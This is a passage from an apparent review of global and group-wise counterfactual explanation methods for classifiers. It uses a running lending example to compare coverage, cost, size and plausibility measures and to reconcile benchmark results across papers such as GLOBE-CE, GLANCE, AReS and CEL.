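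How easy it is to understand one direction with several lengths probably depends on the direction. "Save more; most people need another 4 to 6 units" is one idea, even if it covers five amounts. A direction that combines 3 units of income with 2 of debt and 1 of savings is much harder to picture at five different lengths.

The number of micro-actions also varies widely. Kavouras and colleagues reported averages of 1.5 to 4.2 for the three models trained on German Credit, which rely mostly on categorical features. The average was 513 for logistic regression on HELOC, a credit dataset with only continuous features. The objection is serious for the HELOC model but hardly matters for the German Credit models.

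Shortening the list afterwards doesn't solve the problem. If the lender allows only two amounts along the savings direction, the best choice is "savings +2" and "savings +6", with an average cost of 4.67, compared with 3.33 for two freely chosen actions. Kavouras and colleagues imposed a similar limit in their main comparison, where GLOBE-CE could use only four distances. The limit is fair if the goal is a list of four actions, but it removes the feature that distinguishes GLOBE-CE from other methods.

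Their other objection is that a direction has no endpoint. GLOBE-CE calculates the distance for every input, so the lender could tell B to save 6 more units, but that would be a local counterfactual restricted to a shared direction. For an auditor, the coverage-cost profile largely makes up for the missing endpoint by showing how many people succeed at each distance. A lender who wants to publish advice would do better with fixed actions, although a new applicant can't be sure that one of them will work either.

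### A shared target instead of a shared change

Some summaries give everyone in a group the same target value, so people may have to change by different amounts to reach it. *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (Warren, Keane and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called Group-CF. In one example, Tom works 43 hours a week, Mary 40 and Joe 22, and the explanation for all three is that the model would have predicted a higher income if they had worked 50.

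The idea came from dairy farmers who were trying out a system for predicting udder infections. The system often flagged several similar cows at once and gave a different counterfactual blood-cell count for each. The farmers said they would learn more about patterns of illness in the herd from one common value.

Group-CF pools one input with four of its nearest neighbours in the same class. It uses DiCE to find a counterfactual for each input and notes which features change most often. It then takes values for these features from real members of the desired class, tries each combination of values on every input in the pool, and keeps the combination that changes the most decisions. The resulting group-wise counterfactuals each explain one small pool and do not summarise the whole model.

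For the lender, the target "savings 6" works for all six applicants at an average cost of 3.83. It requires the same changes as the savings direction, but also shows applicants where to stop. The changes are the same because all applicants have the same savings threshold. If applicants with higher debts needed more savings, a shared target would have to be high enough for the most indebted person, and the others would save more than necessary.

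A target can also change a feature in the wrong direction. If A, B and F all receive the target "income 5, debt 3", the lender approves all three, but A's debt goes up from 2 to 3. Warren and colleagues suggest making this less likely by taking values only from people who differ from the group in the right direction. They choose the target by coverage alone, so the selection does not favour "savings 6" over "savings 20". They also report that values from typical members of the wanted class work well. Such people may be far from the decision boundary.

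### Optimising a whole group at once

Operations researchers treat this as a mathematical optimisation problem. They specify exactly what a good set of counterfactuals should achieve and use a general-purpose solver to find one. Carrizosa, Ramírez-Ayerbe and Romero Morales (2024), in *Mathematical optimization modelling for group counterfactual explanations*, compare the problem to deciding where to build warehouses. The affected inputs correspond to customers, the counterfactuals to warehouses, and the size of the change to an input to the transport cost. The aim is to keep the changes small while giving the wanted class a high probability under the classifier.

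The problem depends on how counterfactuals are assigned to inputs. Each input can have one or more counterfactuals of its own, all inputs can share one, or each of a few subgroups can share one. In the last case, the solver also has to choose the subgroups.

Here people share a complete point, with a value for every feature. The best single point for the lender's applicants has an income of 5, a debt of 3 and savings of 1, and reaching it takes 4.67 units of change on average. Such a point makes poor advice, because a third of that change is to savings, which don't affect the decision, and D would even have to give up 3 units of savings. Carrizosa and colleagues describe such a point as a benchmark for the group, an example of an acceptable applicant who is as similar as possible to the people the lender rejected.

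A related method shares only the choice of features. Carrizosa, Ramírez-Ayerbe and Romero Morales (2023), in *Generating Collective Counterfactual Explanations in Score-Based Classification via Mathematical Optimization*, give each input its own counterfactual and minimise

Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − xᵢ′‖² + λ₁ Σᵢ (features changed for input i) + λ₂ (features changed for anyone)

The term with λ₂ connects the inputs. Once one person's counterfactual changes income, everyone else's can do so without adding to this term. For the lender, with λ₁ set to zero, the best solutions are:

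| Features changed for anyone | Sum of squared changes | Best if λ₂ is |
|---|---|---|
| income, debt, savings | 16 | below 29 |
| income, debt | 45 | between 29 and 62 |
| savings | 107 | above 62 |

The last row shows an auditor that savings alone can reverse every rejection, and the first row shows how much smaller the changes are if people can use all three features. Carrizosa and colleagues prove that the problem splits into separate local problems if λ₂ is zero and no other condition connects the inputs. Such a condition could require the counterfactuals to be spread across income brackets, so that they don't all fall in the highest one.

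Users can also set how many inputs must get the wanted class. If only savings may change and five of the six applicants are enough, the solver leaves out applicant B, and the sum of squared changes falls from 107 to 71. Leaving out some inputs keeps a few unusual people from determining the result and identifies them for individual review.

For logistic regression and combinations of decision trees, the problem can be written as a mixed-integer quadratic program. Yes/no variables record whether each feature changes for each input, whether it changes for any input, and which inputs have to succeed. For datasets of moderate size, existing solvers can find a solution and prove that it is optimal, which neither GLOBE-CE nor GLANCE can do. However, this approach requires access to the model's internal structure.

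In *One-for-many Counterfactual Explanations by Column Generation*, Lodi and Ramírez-Ayerbe (2024) look for the smallest number of explanations that together account for every input, with a limit on how many features each explanation may change. Listing all possible explanations would take too long, so they use column generation, which starts with a few candidates and adds others only if they could improve the solution. Their framework also works with black-box classifiers.

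*Optimal transport group counterfactual explanations* (2026) replaces the list with a function that assigns a counterfactual to each member of a group. A bi-Lipschitz constraint limits how much the function can stretch or shrink the distance between any two members, so similar members get similar counterfactuals and different members don't all get the same one. For linear classifiers this problem is convex, so a solver can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. Adding the same constraint to the group method of Carrizosa and colleagues would make that problem non-convex.

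## What do coverage, validity, cost and size measure, and when do they mislead?

Researchers compare global counterfactuals by how many people they help, how much change they require and how short they are, but papers use different measures of each. In *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, Stefanowski (2026) finds no clear guidelines for evaluating counterfactuals beyond checking that they change the decision. Developers usually design a method to do well on particular measures, then report that it beats earlier methods on them. In *CEL*, a library and benchmark of counterfactual methods, Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) add that rankings are unstable because studies use different definitions, data splits and models.

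### Two meanings of coverage

Some papers use "coverage" for the share of affected inputs that receive an action, and others for the share whose decision changes.

| Paper | Share that receives an action | Share whose decision changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rawal and Lakkaraju | cover (as a count) | recourse accuracy |
| Ley and colleagues | no separate name | coverage |
| Kavouras and colleagues | no separate name | effectiveness |
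| Chatzis and colleagues | coverage | 1 minus recourse loss |

If "coverage" means only the share whose decision changes, the quantities are related as follows:

coverage = assignment rate × validity

Three summaries for the lender show why one of these numbers is not enough:

| Summary | Assignment rate | Validity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "savings +2" for applicants with savings of at least 4, nothing for the rest | 2/6 | 2/2 | 2/6 |
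| "savings +2" for applicants with savings of at least 4, "income +2, debt −2" for the rest | 6/6 | 6/6 | 6/6 |
| "income +2" for everyone | 6/6 | 2/6 | 2/6 |

The single rule for high savers has the same perfect validity as the complete tree, but it helps only a third of the applicants. Its coverage is the same as that of "income +2" for everyone, but it does less harm because the four people it doesn't help get no advice. Under "income +2", four people would raise their income without changing the classifier's decision.

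When people choose from a list, everyone has access to every action. The assignment rate is then 100 per cent, so coverage and validity are the same.

Coverage can be low because of the model rather than the summary. Ley and colleagues attribute GLOBE-CE's moderate coverage on one dataset to the model, which seemed to offer many people no way to change the decision within their cost limit. If the lender's applicants could change only 1 unit, a summary could help only A and E, so coverage could not exceed 33 per cent. It is therefore useful to report the maximum possible coverage too, which is the share of people whom at least one allowed action would help.

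In research on graph classifiers, coverage depends on a cost limit. *GCFX* (2026) computes coverage at a chosen cost threshold, so a higher threshold can raise the coverage of the same explanations.

### Whose costs are in the average?

Rawal and Lakkaraju, Ley et al. and Kavouras et al. average cost only over people whose decision changes. A summary therefore scores better on cost if it helps only people who are already close to approval.

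For the lender, "savings +2" alone has an average cost of 2.00 and covers 33 per cent of the applicants. The best two-action summary has an average cost of 3.33 and covers everyone. D and E have the same cost under both.

On real data, a method can have a low average cost but very low coverage. When Ley and colleagues ran AReS on a neural network for the HELOC credit data, its average cost was 1.0, the lowest that a rule with bins can have, but its coverage was 5.4 per cent. *Towards Global Counterfactual-Based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2026) likewise warns that a graph method with low coverage may appear to need only small edits.

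Chatzis and colleagues instead add up the costs for all affected inputs, including those whose action fails. This keeps the same people in every average, but failed actions with low costs improve the average. Suppose the lender's tree gives D and E "savings +2" and everyone else "income +1". The actions work for A, D and E, at an average cost of 1.67. Across all six applicants the average falls to 1.33, because B, C and F each add a cost of only 1 for an action that fails.

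Chatzis and colleagues therefore report failures too, and add the share of failures to the average cost to get an "invalidity" score. Both parts range from 0 to 1. A summary that changed nothing would score 1, since it would fail for everyone at no cost. A summary that worked for everyone would also score 1 if each person had to move from the very bottom of a feature's distribution to the top. Several methods scored above 1 on some datasets, which by this measure is worse than offering no changes.

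### Comparing summaries with different coverage

A cost curve avoids the problem by showing what share of all affected inputs a summary helps within each cost limit. Kavouras and colleagues plot such curves to compare GLANCE with GLOBE-CE. The lender's curves are:

| Cost limit | "savings +2" alone | Best two actions | Savings direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 2/6 | 2/6 | 2/6 |
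| 3 | 2/6 | 2/6 | 2/6 |
| 4 | 2/6 | 6/6 | 3/6 |
| 5 | 2/6 | 6/6 | 5/6 |
| 6 | 2/6 | 6/6 | 6/6 |

The two-action summary is at least as good as "savings +2" at every limit, despite its higher average cost. Its curve crosses that of the savings direction, which is better if people can change only 1 unit but worse if they can change 4 or 5. Once a curve reaches full coverage, the area above it equals the average cost. For the two actions, that area is 1 + 1 + 2/3 + 2/3 = 3.33.

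Another remedy is to compare costs at equal coverage. When Kavouras and colleagues capped GLANCE's coverage in an additional experiment, it had lower costs than all the competing methods. In the lender's case, a list with "income +1" and "savings +1" covers 33 per cent, the same as "savings +2", but at an average cost of 1.00 instead of 2.00. However, the list helps A and E, while "savings +2" helps D and E. Comparing costs only for people whom both summaries help removes this difference.

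Setting a minimum coverage is simpler. Kavouras and colleagues call a summary practical only if it covers at least 80 per cent of the affected inputs, and they consider the lower thresholds in earlier work meaningless. Ley and colleagues had flagged only results with coverage below 10 per cent. Any such threshold is arbitrary. An 80 per cent rule accepts a summary with 81 per cent coverage and a cost of 10, but rejects one with 79 per cent coverage and a cost of 1. Kavouras and colleagues accept that the right threshold depends on the application.

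Pareto dominance doesn't need a threshold or a weight. One summary dominates another if it is at least as good on both coverage and cost and better on one of them. But if cost is averaged only over the people a summary helps, a summary that helps very few is hard to dominate. The lender's two-action summary doesn't dominate "savings +2", because its average cost is higher. In the experiments of Kavouras and colleagues, Fast AReS had coverage below 80 per cent in all 15 combinations of dataset and model, yet GLANCE dominated it in only one.

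Removing dominated candidates can also leave many to choose from. For local counterfactuals, Stefanowski suggests the ideal point method, which picks the candidate closest to an imaginary one with the best value on every measure. For the lender's single actions, the ideal is full coverage at a cost of 1. If both measures are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the actions that cost 3 and 4 tie for closest. Users don't have to set weights, but the rescaling implicitly weights the measures by treating the whole range of costs as equal in importance to the whole range of coverage.

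### How the cost function changes the ranking

Ley et al. and Kavouras et al. measure cost by L1 distance, which adds up the changes in all features. They divide each numerical feature into ten bins, and count a change of one bin width as 1 and a change of category as 1. Rawal and Lakkaraju add up the learned costs of the features that change, regardless of how much each one changes. Chatzis et al. use the maximum percentile shift, which counts only the largest change.

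These functions can rank the same applicant's options differently. F can get a loan through "income +1, debt −1" or through "savings +4". Suppose every feature has a learned cost of 1 and "savings +4" moves F past 8 per cent of applicants, compared with 15 per cent for the raise in the earlier example.

| Cost function | "income +1, debt −1" | "savings +4" | Lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 distance in units | 2 | 4 | income and debt |
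| Learned feature costs | 2 | 1 | savings |
| Maximum percentile shift | 0.15 | 0.08 | savings |

Published rankings also differ between cost functions. For a tree-based model of the German Credit data, Kavouras and colleagues report an average L1 cost of 1.06 for GLANCE and 2.73 for the Counterfactual Explanation Tree of Kanamori and colleagues. With the maximum percentile shift, Chatzis and colleagues report 0.50 for GLANCE and 0.12 for the Counterfactual Explanation Tree. The cost function may not be the whole reason, because both methods had full coverage in the L1 comparison, but the Counterfactual Explanation Tree failed for 25 per cent of people in the other.

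The maximum percentile shift also has a weakness with yes/no features. Taken literally, its formula gives any flip between 0 and 1 a cost equal to the share of people who have a 1. If 95 per cent of applicants have a telephone and 2 per cent have a doctorate, getting a telephone has a cost of 0.95 and getting a doctorate has a cost of 0.02.

Costs measured in bins aren't comparable between papers that use different bins. A raise worth a fifth of the income range costs 2 with ten equal bins and 10 with fifty. Dividing the fifty-bin costs by five wouldn't make them comparable, because a change of category, such as job type, costs 1 in both cases. With four bins, the raise would cost 0.8, less than a change of job type, but with ten it would cost twice as much as that change. The number of bins can therefore change which action a method recommends.

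Cost also depends on whether the bins have equal widths or hold equal numbers of people. Ley et al. and Kavouras et al. describe their bins as equal intervals but also refer to a cost "per decile", and deciles normally contain equal numbers of people. If most applicants have small savings and a few are rich, nearly everyone falls into the first of ten equal intervals, while deciles would divide the small savers into several groups.

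Even costs reported on the same nominal scale may not be comparable. For the HELOC data and the same type of model, Ley and colleagues report an average cost of 2.4 at 80 per cent coverage for the version of GLOBE-CE with several directions. Kavouras and colleagues report a cost of 128 at 78 per cent coverage. Much of the gap is probably because Ley and colleagues excluded changes with a cost above 10, while Kavouras and colleagues allowed only four fixed actions.

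Ley and colleagues point out that a person's actual effort also varies over time, and that the cost of one change can depend on another. A cost model that captured all this might need so much personal information that it would violate people's privacy.

### What the size of a summary leaves out

The number of actions or rules is a poor measure of how much there is to read. Rawal and Lakkaraju therefore also limit the number of conditions per rule and the number of subgroups, but a limit of 20 rules with 7 conditions each still allows 140 conditions, not counting the new values the rules recommend.

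Some of the lender's earlier summaries show the difference. In the next table, each condition, question or changed feature counts as one item.

| Summary | Size | Items to read |
|---|---|---|
| AReS rules for A, B, D, E and F | 3 rules | 11 |
| Tree with one question | 2 actions | 4 |
| List with the same two actions | 2 actions | 3 |

The list is the shortest, but readers have to find out which action works for whom. The tree has one more item but shows them this. Counting items doesn't measure the extra work that the list leaves to readers.

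The number of directions likewise excludes the micro-actions. Kavouras and colleagues counted 67 micro-actions in the default output of GLOBE-CE on the COMPAS data, which concern reoffending.

Sparsity can also mislead. Furman and colleagues measure it as the fraction of features that change, so it depends on how many features the dataset has. Changing one feature gives 0.5 in their smallest dataset, which has 2 features, and about 0.016 in one with 64, although the reader has one change to understand both times.

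Rawal and Lakkaraju found that AReS needed about 10 to 15 rules to reach its highest accuracy, and they cite earlier research to argue that people can cope with this many. However, automated measures are a poor substitute for asking people. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) found that such measures were only weakly associated with human ratings of counterfactuals, and that the associations varied greatly between datasets. Combining more measures did not predict the ratings better and often predicted them worse. More readability counts may therefore describe a summary more fully without showing whether people understand it.

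### When changed inputs stop resembling real data

Plausibility measures estimate whether a changed input lies where real data are common. Furman and colleagues use a normalizing flow, a neural network that estimates how dense the data are at any point. They train it on the inputs that the classifier puts in each class and take the logarithm of the estimated density as the plausibility score, where higher is better. For the lender, the score would show whether a changed applicant resembles the people who get loans.

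Log-densities are useful for comparing methods on one dataset, but not across datasets, because they depend on the number of features and their units. Recording income in pounds instead of thousands of pounds lowers every log-density by ln 1000, or about 6.9, without making any counterfactual less plausible.

The local outlier factor (LOF) compares a point with its nearest neighbours. *ACE* (2025) gives the formula

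LOF(x) = average of density(z) / density(x) over the nearest neighbours z of x

where a point's density is higher the closer its own neighbours are. A value of about 1 is normal. A value of 3 means that the neighbours are in places three times as dense, so x is probably an outlier.

Papers report this measure on different scales. *FCx* (2026) aims for values near 1. *ACE* uses software that reverses the sign, and accepts anything above −1.5. *CONFEX* (2025) reports +1 for a plausible counterfactual and −1 for an implausible one, so a score of −1 that is normal in *ACE* would indicate an implausible counterfactual in *CONFEX*.

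*Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (Parmentier and Vidal, 2021) uses an isolation forest instead. It divides the data at random and treats a point as an outlier if a few divisions separate it from all the others. The method includes this outlier score in the search, so that the search avoids implausible changes from the start.

A shared action moves every member of a group by the same amount, so an action large enough to take the group's centre across the decision boundary can push someone already at the edge beyond the range of real data. For example, "income +2, debt −2" gives A, B, C and F possible values, but a new applicant with an income of 4 and a debt of 1 would end up with a debt of −1.

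The outlying members of a group don't always lose plausibility in this way, though Furman and colleagues consider it inevitable. If approved applicants are as varied as rejected ones and differ from them by roughly the shared action, the action can give everyone in the group a profile similar to those of real approved applicants. The risk is greatest when the desired class is more tightly clustered than the group moving into it.

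Averages can hide individual implausible results. Suppose nine people in a group have a log-density of −2 after the change and one has −40. The mean is −5.8, which is far from everyone's value, and the median is −2, which gives no sign of the outlier. The share of people whose log-density falls below a fixed threshold would be more informative. It still wouldn't show whether the change is possible, because a change that turns a 50-year-old applicant into a typical 30-year-old one would score as plausible even though nobody can get younger.

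### Other data splits and new applicants

A summary can also do well by luck. To check this, Kavouras and colleagues divide the data into five parts and repeat each experiment with a different part held out. They call a result unstable if the standard deviation of coverage is more than 5 percentage points, or if the standard deviation of cost is more than half the average cost. For GLOBE-CE and a neural network trained on HELOC, the average coverage was 47 per cent with a standard deviation of 45. Coverage must therefore have been very low in some runs and very high in others, so the average describes the method's performance poorly.

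A method can get the same scores on every run and still recommend different actions. If one run returned "income +2" for the lender and the next returned "savings +2", both would have 33 per cent coverage and an average cost of 2.00. The standard deviations across runs would be zero, although the two actions help entirely different people. Detecting this also requires comparing the actions or checking who benefits from them.

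Coverage measured on the inputs used to build a summary may overstate how well the summary works for other inputs. Rawal and Lakkaraju trained their classifiers on one half of the data, but used the other half both to build the summaries and to test them. Ley and colleagues also built and tested summaries on the same inputs in their main experiments. When they tested AReS and GLOBE-CE on unseen inputs, the results hardly changed, and GLOBE-CE did slightly better than AReS. The trees of Chatzis and colleagues also performed similarly on new inputs from the Employee Attrition data, where the average distance between old and new results was 0.04, with cost and the share of failures both on a scale from 0 to 1.

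Such a test is easier for a direction to pass than for a fixed action. GLOBE-CE can run the classifier again for each new applicant and find a new distance, so the test checks only whether the direction still works, whereas a fixed action has to work unchanged. If the lender published "save up to 6 more units", a fair test would also keep that limit fixed and count a new applicant with an overdraft as a failure.

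## What do benchmarks show when local, group-wise and global methods are compared?

The lender's six applicants need 1.67 units of change on average if each gets a local counterfactual, and 3.33 if they share two actions. Benchmarks could measure this gap for real models, but most papers compare shared explanations only with other shared explanations. CEL, the benchmark that Furman and colleagues published in July 2026, runs local, group-wise and global methods on the same datasets and models.

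### One protocol for all three kinds

CEL compares 14 methods. Ten are local, including DiCE and the method of Wachter and colleagues. CEL classifies AReS and GLOBE-CE as global, and GLANCE and T-CREx as group-wise. It also runs GLANCE with a single group, which makes it a global method.

Of the 18 datasets, 13 are for classification and five are for predicting a number. For each classification dataset, Furman and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a small neural network. They divided the data into five parts, trained on four and explained inputs from the fifth, and repeated this for each part. They scored every method on validity, distance, the share of features changed, plausibility and computing time.

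In 2021, the Python library CARLA brought together several methods, datasets and measures. But according to Furman and colleagues, it did not fully standardise the models, data preparation or feature restrictions. Two teams using CARLA could therefore get results that were not comparable.

Most local methods in CEL had perfect validity. CADEX found the closest counterfactuals, but its validity was only moderate on data that mixed numbers and categories. SACE, which builds on existing cases, made much larger changes to the inputs. Among the seven local methods in the main classification results, average computing time ranged from 11.7 seconds for CCHVAE to 474 seconds for CEGP.

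Results for the shared explanations varied more:

| Method | Validity | Changed inputs |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBE-CE | perfect or nearly so | small changes |
| GLANCE with one group | perfect or nearly so | further away than those of AReS, but with fewer features changed |
| AReS | moderate, and only 0.17 on Adult | close when the change works, but the least plausible of the global methods |
| GLANCE with several groups | close to that of local methods | less plausible than those of local methods |
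| T-CREx | very low | closer and more plausible than those of GLANCE when the change works |

The small distances for AReS and T-CREx are weak evidence in their favour, because a method that fails for most people may succeed only for those already close to the decision boundary.

In Furman and colleagues' results, AReS was the only global method that lost much validity; GLOBE-CE and GLANCE with one group lost almost none. They attribute the difference to AReS looking for "a single universal fixed change", whereas GLOBE-CE and GLANCE let the size of the change vary. These results contradict their conclusion that group-wise methods recover the validity that global methods lose.

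That description fits neither AReS nor GLANCE. In their experiments, Rawal and Lakkaraju let AReS use up to 20 rules for as many as ten subgroups. CEL's documentation page, *Counterfactual Methods*, lists AReS under "Actionable rules". GLANCE chooses fixed actions, so with one group it offers everyone the same change, as "Savings +6" does for the lender's applicants, and it still had nearly perfect validity. A single fixed action can work for everyone if it is large enough, which fits the greater distances that CEL found for GLANCE. If CEL's version of AReS returns only one change, the benchmark tested a much weaker method than the original.

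The main text also doesn't report the size of any summary. A fifth of the Adult data is about 6,500 people. If three quarters of them are in the unwanted class, a local method produces about 4,900 explanations and GLANCE with one group produces one. Both can score close to 1 for validity, so the table of results doesn't show this difference in size, which is the main reason for choosing one over the other.

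The choice of models probably helped GLOBE-CE. CEL averages its results over logistic regression and a neural network, and includes no ensembles of decision trees. A single direction can be as good as separate local counterfactuals when the classifier is linear, as logistic regression is. Direction-based methods have done much less well in comparisons that include tree models.

Furman and Zięba, who co-wrote CEL, also helped develop PPCEF, one of the ten local methods. PPCEF scored well on validity and plausibility, and both it and the benchmark's plausibility score use normalizing flows. Furman and Zięba had no such stake in the global and group-wise results, because they developed none of those methods.

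### A limit of four actions

Kavouras and colleagues did control size when they compared GLANCE with five other methods, allowing each at most four actions. The comparison covered five datasets and three types of model: logistic regression, a neural network and XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. The table gives coverage and average cost for three of the 15 combinations of dataset and model. Cost is measured in bins, with ten per numerical feature.

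| Method | German Credit, XGBoost | HELOC, logistic regression | HELOC, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast AReS | 51%, 1.00 | 9%, 1.12 | 8%, 1.16 |
| Counterfactual Explanation Tree | 100%, 2.73 | 100%, 3.57 | 87%, 12.51 |
| Group-CF | 100%, 5.78 | 91%, 2.40 | 78%, 5.63 |
| GLOBE-CE, one direction | 77%, 2.52 | 99.9%, 0.66 | 28%, 32.73 |
| GLOBE-CE, several directions | 87%, 2.66 | 99.9%, 1.63 | 78%, 128.00 |
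| GLANCE | 100%, 1.06 | 100%, 1.55 | 99%, 19.99 |

On HELOC, the type of model matters more than the choice between most of these methods. For logistic regression, a single direction of change works for nearly everyone, and the changes are less than half as large as GLANCE's. With XGBoost, the same method fails for 72 per cent of people, and the rest have to make changes about 50 times as large. GLANCE's changes also become about thirteen times as large, although its coverage stays high.

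GLANCE dominated the other method in 41 of 72 head-to-head comparisons, meaning that it was at least as good on both coverage and cost and better on one. It was dominated once, and neither method dominated in the other 30. Three more comparisons are missing because the Counterfactual Explanation Tree did not finish on the Adult dataset within 20 hours for any of the three models.

GLANCE dominated GLOBE-CE most often, in 13 of 15 cases when GLOBE-CE used one direction and 12 of 15 when it used several. It dominated Group-CF in nine of 15 cases and the Counterfactual Explanation Tree in six of 12. GLANCE was dominated only once, for the neural network on HELOC, where GLOBE-CE with several directions covered 99.96 per cent of people at a cost of 11.07 and GLANCE covered 99.94 per cent at 11.24. This difference is not meaningful, because the cost of GLOBE-CE varied widely between the five parts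 of the data, with a standard deviation of 8.6.

Dominance counts also do not show how often a method falls below the 80 per cent coverage that Kavouras and colleagues require of a practical summary. GLANCE never fell below it, Fast AReS always did, and the other methods each did so in two to five of the 15 cases. GLANCE was also the most consistent across the five parts of the data.

GLOBE-CE usually finished within seconds and took at most 30. GLANCE typically took less than 300 seconds, and Fast AReS took between 150 and 400. Group-CF took up to 3,500 seconds, and the Counterfactual Explanation Tree took up to 17,000.

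A 2024 preprint of the same paper also tested T-GLANCE, a tree version of the method that finds its actions by dividing people into subgroups. Searching by subgroup made no consistent difference. The tree version had the lower average cost in seven of the 15 combinations and the list version in eight, and each always covered at least 94 per cent of people. The largest proportional difference in cost was on Adult with XGBoost, where the average was 1.80 for the tree version and 5.98 for the list. However, the paper defines coverage and cost for people who can choose any action on the list, so these scores may not show what would happen if everyone had to take their own subgroup's action.

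### Directions against rules in 2023

GLOBE-CE had looked much stronger three years earlier. Ley and colleagues compared it with AReS and Fast AReS on four datasets and the same three types of model. These are some of their results, with coverage, average cost and computing time in seconds:

| Method | COMPAS, neural network | Default Credit, logistic regression | HELOC, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
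| AReS | 51%, 2.31, 101 s | 31%, 1.2, 9,999 s | 1.7%, 1.0, 9,999 s |
| Fast AReS | 64%, 1.45, 32 s | 99%, 2.1, 18 s | 28%, 2.1, 94 s |
| GLOBE-CE, one direction | 66%, 1.53, 7 s | 100%, 1.0, 3 s | 58%, 2.4, 5 s |
| GLOBE-CE, three directions | 70%, 1.46, 9 s | 100%, 1.0, 7 s | 80%, 2.4, 6 s |

The AReS runs that took 9,999 seconds seem to have hit a time limit. AReS's coverage on HELOC was below 6 per cent for every model, while Fast AReS did far better in a few minutes. Ley and colleagues acknowledge that AReS could cover more people with several more hours, but they consider this too slow for such simple datasets.

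Adding directions helped most where a single direction performed worst. On HELOC with XGBoost, going from one direction to three raised coverage from 58 to 80 per cent without raising the average cost. Extra directions made no visible difference on Default Credit with logistic regression, as expected for a linear classifier. On German Credit with XGBoost, coverage fell from 95 to 83 per cent when directions were added. Any set that included the original direction would have covered at least as many people, so the random search must have caused the fall, not the use of several directions.

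### Does an exact search do better?

Chatzis and colleagues compared SOGAR, their exact search for trees of actions, with the Counterfactual Explanation Tree, AReS, GLOBE-CE, GLANCE and T-CREx. They used four datasets and three models: a neural network, XGBoost and LightGBM, which also combines decision trees. The results are averages over ten divisions of the data, with a time limit of one hour. Costs are on a scale from 0 to 1, based on how many other people a change moves someone past. For the XGBoost models, the results on two datasets were:

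| Method | German Credit: cost | German Credit: failures | Adult: cost | Adult: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual Explanation Tree | 0.12 | 25% | not finished | not finished |
| AReS | 0.41 | 13% | not finished | not finished |
| GLOBE-CE | 0.92 | 25% | 0.98 | 0% |
| GLANCE | 0.50 | under 1% | 0.96 | under 1% |
| SOGAR | 0.09 | 2% | 0.30 | 34% |

SOGAR had the lowest sum of cost and failures for all 12 combinations of dataset and model. Its advantage is clear on German Credit, where it leaves almost no one without a working action and its cost is less than a fifth of GLANCE's. On Adult, which method is better depends on how one weighs cost against failures. SOGAR's summary fails for a third of people, while GLANCE's works for nearly everyone but requires very large changes.

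Under the 80 per cent rule of Kavouras and colleagues, the reported SOGAR summary would be impractical in three of the 12 cases, and the GLANCE summary in none. SOGAR finds many other summaries that balance cost and failures differently, and some of these might pass, but Chatzis and colleagues report only the one with the lowest sum of the two.

This way of reporting favours SOGAR. Its result is the best of up to several thousand summaries, selected by the same score used to compare the methods, while each of the other methods is represented by one summary produced with its authors' default settings. SOGAR also minimises the same cost that the table reports. GLANCE prioritises coverage and does not use cost in its final choice, so its high costs are partly a result of its design.

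T-CREx again failed for most people, with failure rates of 64 to 84 per cent on the Employee Attrition data. One explanation is that people who make the smallest change needed to enter a T-CREx region stop at its edge, where the classifier may still refuse them. This is more likely than an error in one team's setup, because CEL also found very low success rates.

On Adult, GLANCE was faster here than GLOBE-CE (32 to 47 seconds against 171 to 205), although GLOBE-CE had been faster in the tests of Kavouras and colleagues. They mention that GLOBE-CE slows down on datasets with many categories because it has to turn each category into a separate yes/no feature. SOGAR took between 26 seconds and about 21 minutes, but a single run produces all its summaries.

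### Why the same method gets different scores

For neural networks trained on German Credit, four papers report four different levels of coverage for AReS or its faster version:

| Paper | Version | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Rawal and Lakkaraju | original, up to 20 rules | 78% |
| Ley and colleagues | their own implementation, up to 20 rules | 73% |
| Chatzis and colleagues | AReS with default settings | 61% |
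| Kavouras and colleagues | Fast AReS, up to four actions | 52% |

The limit on size probably explains much of the last figure, because Fast AReS covered 72 per cent when Ley and colleagues allowed 20 rules. The two studies differ far more for logistic regression on Default Credit, where Fast AReS covered 99 per cent of people in Ley and colleagues' tests and 11 per cent in those of Kavouras and colleagues. A low limit particularly reduces the coverage of rules because each rule applies only to people with certain current values, so four rules may not apply to most people, whereas anyone can try each of four actions.

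The largest gap between reported results for AReS is on COMPAS with a neural network. Rawal and Lakkaraju report that it worked for 99.37 per cent of affected people, while Ley and colleagues report 51 per cent. Both allowed 20 rules, so the size of the rule set can't explain the gap.

The two teams explained different networks. Rawal and Lakkaraju used one with three layers, trained on half of a dataset of 7,214 defendants. Ley and colleagues used one with five layers, trained on 80 per cent of a version with 6,172. No method Ley and colleagues tried on their network covered more than 70 per cent of people, which they attribute to the network itself, so 51 per cent is a less serious failure than it seems. Changing the model also made a large difference in Rawal and Lakkaraju's paper, where AReS covered 72 per cent on COMPAS with a random forest, another combination of decision trees.

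The tests also covered different people. Rawal and Lakkaraju explained decisions about people who were not in the model's training data, while Ley and colleagues used the training data itself. A model's predictions can be more confident on its training data, which may put those inputs further from the decision boundary.

The implementations also differed, because Ley and colleagues used a simplified search. In their tests on German Credit, the original version of AReS considered only combinations of values that met a minimum frequency, which ranged from 17 to 39 per cent of the data, compared with 1 per cent in the original paper. If they did something similar for COMPAS, AReS had far fewer rules to choose from. Setting the cost weights to zero should have raised coverage, so it can't explain the lower score. Ley and colleagues report that their version comes close to the original results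 if it has enough time, but the COMPAS run took only 101 seconds. The papers don't show how much each difference contributed.

The disagreement about GLOBE-CE is easier to explain. For HELOC with XGBoost and one direction, Ley and colleagues report 58 per cent coverage at a cost of 2.4, while Kavouras and colleagues report 28 per cent at a cost of 32.7. With one direction or several, Ley and colleagues capped the cost at 10, whereas Kavouras and colleagues set no such cap but allowed only four distances.

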